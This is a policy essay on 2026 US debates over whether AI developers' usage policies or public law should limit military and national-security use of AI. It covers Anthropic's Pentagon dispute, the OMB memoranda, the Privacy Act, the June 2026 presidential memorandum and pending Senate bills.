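In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said the Pentagon wanted accurate, relevant models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The next month he told Anthropic that no vendor would have "veto power" over the department. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, makes the argument more carefully, attributing public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process.

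There is a serious argument that elected government, rather than a company, should set the limits. If a commander orders an illegal strike, Congress can investigate, a court martial can try the commander, and voters can remove the president, but voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. A company might also refuse for reasons most Americans would dislike. For example, a developer with large sales in China might forbid the Pentagon to use its model for planning the defence of Taiwan.

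The main objection to letting the law set the limits is that it offers little protection where Congress hasn't passed one. Senator Elissa Slotkin told Pentagon officials at a hearing, "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law", according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. The same article quotes Pentagon official Sean Parnell as saying that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal. Whether it is illegal depends on whether "mass surveillance" includes buying and analysing location records in bulk, since government lawyers have argued that buying them needs no warrant.

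Congress had not required suppliers to accept the any-lawful-use term either. Hegseth imposed it in a memorandum.

Calling a refusal a "veto" also overstates its effect when the government can buy from another company. The word was more accurate in January 2026 than it was by May, when eight other companies had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. In its memorandum, the White House criticises earlier "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Having several suppliers addresses that problem without forcing any of them to accept every use.

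### Anthropic's case

Anthropic made separate arguments for its two restrictions. It objected to autonomous weapons because it didn't think Claude was reliable enough for them. Similarly, a crane manufacturer can refuse to certify a five-tonne crane for eight tonnes without interfering in building policy.

The surveillance restriction is more political, because Claude would probably be good at analysing bulk data about Americans. Dario Amodei argued that AI allows things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Anthropic shouldn't have to take part in them until the law is updated. Senator Chris Coons defended companies that the government had punished for refusing "demands to perform illegal acts", according to *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). Calling the acts illegal goes further than Amodei's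 argument, which was about surveillance that the law permits.

One objection is that nobody chose Anthropic to fill gaps in the law. It can also change how it fills them at any time, as it did when it loosened its policy for Pentagon work beyond the exceptions it had announced. Someone who trusts Anthropic to set limits would also have to accept whatever limits xAI sets, even if it sets none.

But Anthropic wasn't claiming the right to decide for the whole government. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and by June the Pentagon reported that the move was causing little disruption. It is hard to argue both that the refusal endangered military operations and that Claude was easy to replace. The objection would be much stronger against a developer whose model had no substitute.

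### The case for legislation

Tillipman, the procurement law scholar, calls the current arrangement "regulation by contract" and considers it "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Companies and officials negotiate surveillance rules in private, and these bind only the parties who sign them. In OpenAI's March amendment, for example, the company's chief executive announced new surveillance terms on social media after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and while some users were boycotting OpenAI. According to Tillipman, public backlash drove the change, rather than a formal legal or governance review.

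Civil liberties groups focus less on who signs the contract than on what the government may do. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a House subcommittee that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*). Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon could use commercial language models against Americans.

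But Congress may take years to act, or may authorise the surveillance these groups oppose. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a major power for foreign surveillance, lapsed on 12 June because Congress repeatedly deadlocked over renewing it, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If Congress can't agree to renew a power that intelligence agencies badly want, a developer could wait a long time for it to restrict one.

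Still, the dispute over private limits seems to have helped the case for public ones. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) attributes the Senate's new interest to unease about the administration's AI policies, and describes Hegseth's memorandum and the treatment of Anthropic as part of the background. Legislation is the better place for a lasting rule on surveillance, but Congress might not have considered one in 2026 if Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

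### What agencies must do under the OMB memoranda

Some public rules already apply whatever a developer's policy allows. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. It sets safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who use it. They must also keep it under human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal.

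Suppose a border agency has Claude score travellers, and officers search the people with the highest scores. This is almost certainly a high-impact use under OMB's rules, so the agency would have to find out how well the scores work before officers relied on them. OMB would let the agency continue scoring once it had met the requirements. Anthropic's usage policy doesn't require the agency to check the scores, but it would forbid the scoring unless the travellers had been notified or had consented.

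The memorandum also lets agencies avoid safeguards in some cases. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would seriously impede critical operations. The agency could also argue that an officer's judgment was the principal basis for each search and the score only a minor factor. Appeals are a particular problem for watchlisting because the government generally won't tell people whether they are on the list.

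The other April memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI. It tells agencies to negotiate terms that let them carry out the safeguards, avoid dependence on one supplier, and stop suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. It also encourages agencies to require notice before a supplier adds new AI features. Such notice might have helped GSA when its building maintenance software arrived with a chatbot. These terms mostly protect the government from its suppliers, and they don't require an agency to accept a supplier's restrictions.

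In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, a memo on political bias in language models. It requires agencies buying a model to ask the supplier for its acceptable-use policy, along with technical documentation, guidance for users and a way to report problems. The purchase file could therefore contain Anthropic's ban on tracking people even if the contracting officer hasn't agreed to it.

Having the policy on file could still matter in a dispute. If an agency had accepted OpenAI's usage policies, a copy in the file would make it harder for officials to claim they didn't know a use was forbidden. Their knowledge could affect damages, because OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to willful misconduct. But if a reseller had supplied an old copy, as Thomson Reuters did when it published Anthropic's 2023 policy, the agency would have good evidence that it had misunderstood the rules.

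OMB enforces the memoranda by supervising agencies. Neither a traveller nor a developer could ordinarily sue an agency for ignoring them.

### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 is harder to withdraw because Congress passed it. It mainly covers records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier. The agency must publish a notice describing each system of these records, keep only relevant and necessary information, and limit who it shares that information with. If an analyst has a model summarise a traveller's posts and files the summary under the traveller's name, the Act generally applies, even if a contractor runs the filing system for the agency.

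The Act also restricts records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as which protests they attend or what they write about the government. An agency can keep such a record only if a statute or the person concerned authorises it, or if the record is pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. Of the Act's rules, this one most resembles a developer's ban on surveillance. Law enforcement agencies can exempt their systems from many of the other rules but not from this one. But the exception for law enforcement activity is broad, and an agency would probably invoke it for a watchlist.

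The Privacy Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents. The FBI has exempted its watchlist records from the rules that let people see and correct their files. Agencies can also share records for any "routine use" they have described in a published notice, if that use is compatible with the purpose for which they collected the information.

Suing is difficult too. To win damages, a plaintiff must show that the agency acted intentionally or wilfully, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the plaintiff must also have lost money. If officers humiliated an American at an airport because of an unlawful record, that person might recover nothing if they lost no wages from the delay.

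Language models expose another weakness in the Privacy Act. When it passed in 1974, an official who wanted to know about someone usually had to look up that person's file. Today an analyst could give a model a million posts and ask which writers seem hostile to immigration officers. Because the analyst searched by opinion rather than by name, much of the Act may not apply until the agency starts keeping files on the people the model found. This supports Amodei's argument that existing law wasn't written for AI.

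### What changes for national security systems

OMB memos M-25-21 and M-25-22 don't cover AI in national security systems, which are broadly those that agencies use for intelligence, military command or weapons, or to hold classified information. Watchlisting involves both national security systems and other systems. Intelligence officials keep a classified database of suspected international terrorists, while the FBI's Threat Screening Center distributes a list that is sensitive but unclassified. A model that ranked suspects in the classified database would be outside the memos' safeguards, but the same model might be covered when it matched names against the FBI's list.

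President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its accompanying framework used to set limits for national security systems. The framework barred agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes that ban.

The White House memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which adds little to a rule that agencies must obey the law. It also requires agencies to respect civil liberties and makes their leaders accountable for doing so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to these rights. This criticism has some support in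 the text, because the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Officials had until early September to issue a replacement governance policy, which was to follow M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate".

The new memorandum is more specific about suppliers, requiring agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. A developer negotiating a new national security contract would find it very difficult to keep the right to suspend service over a use its policy forbids.

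OpenAI's safety stack might also conflict with this requirement, since a classifier that blocks a request prevents a use. The same list of forbidden capabilities ends with the power to "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval". If the condition about knowledge and approval applies to the whole list, the Pentagon could approve OpenAI's classifiers in advance. If it applies only to modifying a system, as the grammar suggests, approval might not be enough.

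The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. This includes contracts where the company is a subcontractor, so selling through Palantir does not exempt a developer. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The rules cover agencies that "otherwise serve a national security role", and the memorandum is addressed to the FBI director and the homeland security secretary as well as the Pentagon. It could therefore affect contracts for watchlisting.

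### The bills of 2026

Several Democratic senators tried to put limits like Anthropic's into law. Slotkin introduced a bill in March to stop the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. Kirsten Gillibrand's *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced on 2 June, would also bar most fully autonomous weapons and require senior officials to approve high-consequence uses of AI and notify Congress, according to NOTUS. Adam Schiff proposed rules on lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance on 8 June (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails*, 2026).

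Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill the same day as Schiff, and theirs got further. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted its language into the annual defence bill, which sets Pentagon policy and authorises its spending. The committee's bill includes sections on human oversight of force and prohibited uses of AI, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

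Descriptions of the surveillance ban differ on whom it protects and what it prohibits. Senator Chris Coons's press release describes a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, while his office's *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) refers to mass surveillance of "persons inside the United States". An unofficial summary, PolicyRisk's *S4707*, describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the country without a warrant based on probable cause. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the committee's version with the same four verbs.

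A warrant requirement would protect a single protester whom analysts were following, but a ban on mass surveillance might not. If the ban covers everyone in the country, it would protect a foreign tourist in Chicago, which OpenAI's Pentagon agreement probably doesn't. Liang found the committee's surveillance language less specific than that of the other Democratic proposals.

The bill would allow lethal autonomous weapons with "appropriate levels of human judgment", which makes it more permissive than the phrase "ban on killer robots" suggests. It would also tell the Pentagon to maximise its use of AI. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and stop it, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Small Wars Journal pointed out that the bill would put the Pentagon's existing human-judgment policy into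 law just as the president has ordered the department to rewrite that policy.

By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted any of these limits. The committee approved the defence bill by 18 votes to 9 in June. Slotkin welcomed its "first-ever guardrails on DoD AI use" but voted against it because of its cost and because it did not address the war with Iran (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee*, 2026). On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating the bill, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026), but the motion needed 60 votes.

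By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, while the Senate still had only its committee's text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Lawmakers were still weighing additions to the bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun. The House committee's version requires the Pentagon to update its own directive and defers more to the department than the Senate's does. Because both chambers must agree on a final text, negotiators could drop the Senate's surveillance ban.

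### A contract limit compared with a statute

The table compares a restriction in a developer's contract with a statutory ban like the one in the Senate bill.

| | Contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The parties that agreed to it | Every agency it covers, whichever model they use |
| Who can see a breach | The developer, if it has access to the right records | Inspectors general and congressional committees, if they investigate |
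| Who can sue | Usually the contractor, which may be a reseller | People harmed, if the law lets them sue and they can prove harm |
| Who can change it | The parties, possibly in secret | Congress, usually with the president's signature |

Suppose Pentagon analysts want to build files on 500 protesters from purchased data. If OpenAI's contract clearly forbade this, the analysts could use another supplier's model or download an open-weight one. A statute that barred the Pentagon from building such files would apply whichever model they used, even if it came inside an integrator's product and they couldn't identify its developer.

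Inspectors general and congressional committees can examine classified records that a developer has no right to see, though a statute wouldn't automatically reveal breaches. The Senate bill would also require yearly briefings on GenAI.mil, including how often staff chose each model and whether they used it for administrative, analytical or other work. The files on protesters would probably appear in those figures as "analytical" work, so a committee would have to ask further questions to find them.

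The protesters couldn't sue under OpenAI's contract because they aren't parties to it. They might be able to sue under a statute, but only if they found out about the files. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was intercepting, or was about to intercept, their communications. The published summaries of the Senate's ban don't mention a right to sue. A statute would still help an analyst who objected to the work, because federal whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct more clearly than reports that an agency broke a supplier's terms.

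Contracts are much easier to change than statutes. OpenAI announced new surveillance terms three days after announcing its Pentagon agreement, and the two sides could remove them just as quickly. Presidential memoranda are somewhat more durable, but Biden's lasted less than two years. The Privacy Act has lasted more than fifty, though its coverage still depends heavily on whether an agency retrieves records by name. If Congress wrote a bad definition of surveillance in 2026, it might last for decades, whereas a developer could fix the same mistake in a contract at the next renewal.

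Even if Congress enacted the Senate's ban, it would bind only the Pentagon. The FBI and the border agencies do much of the government's watchlisting, and they could keep using AI for it under their existing rules. A developer that objected would still have to get its restriction into those agencies' contracts, or refuse to supply them.
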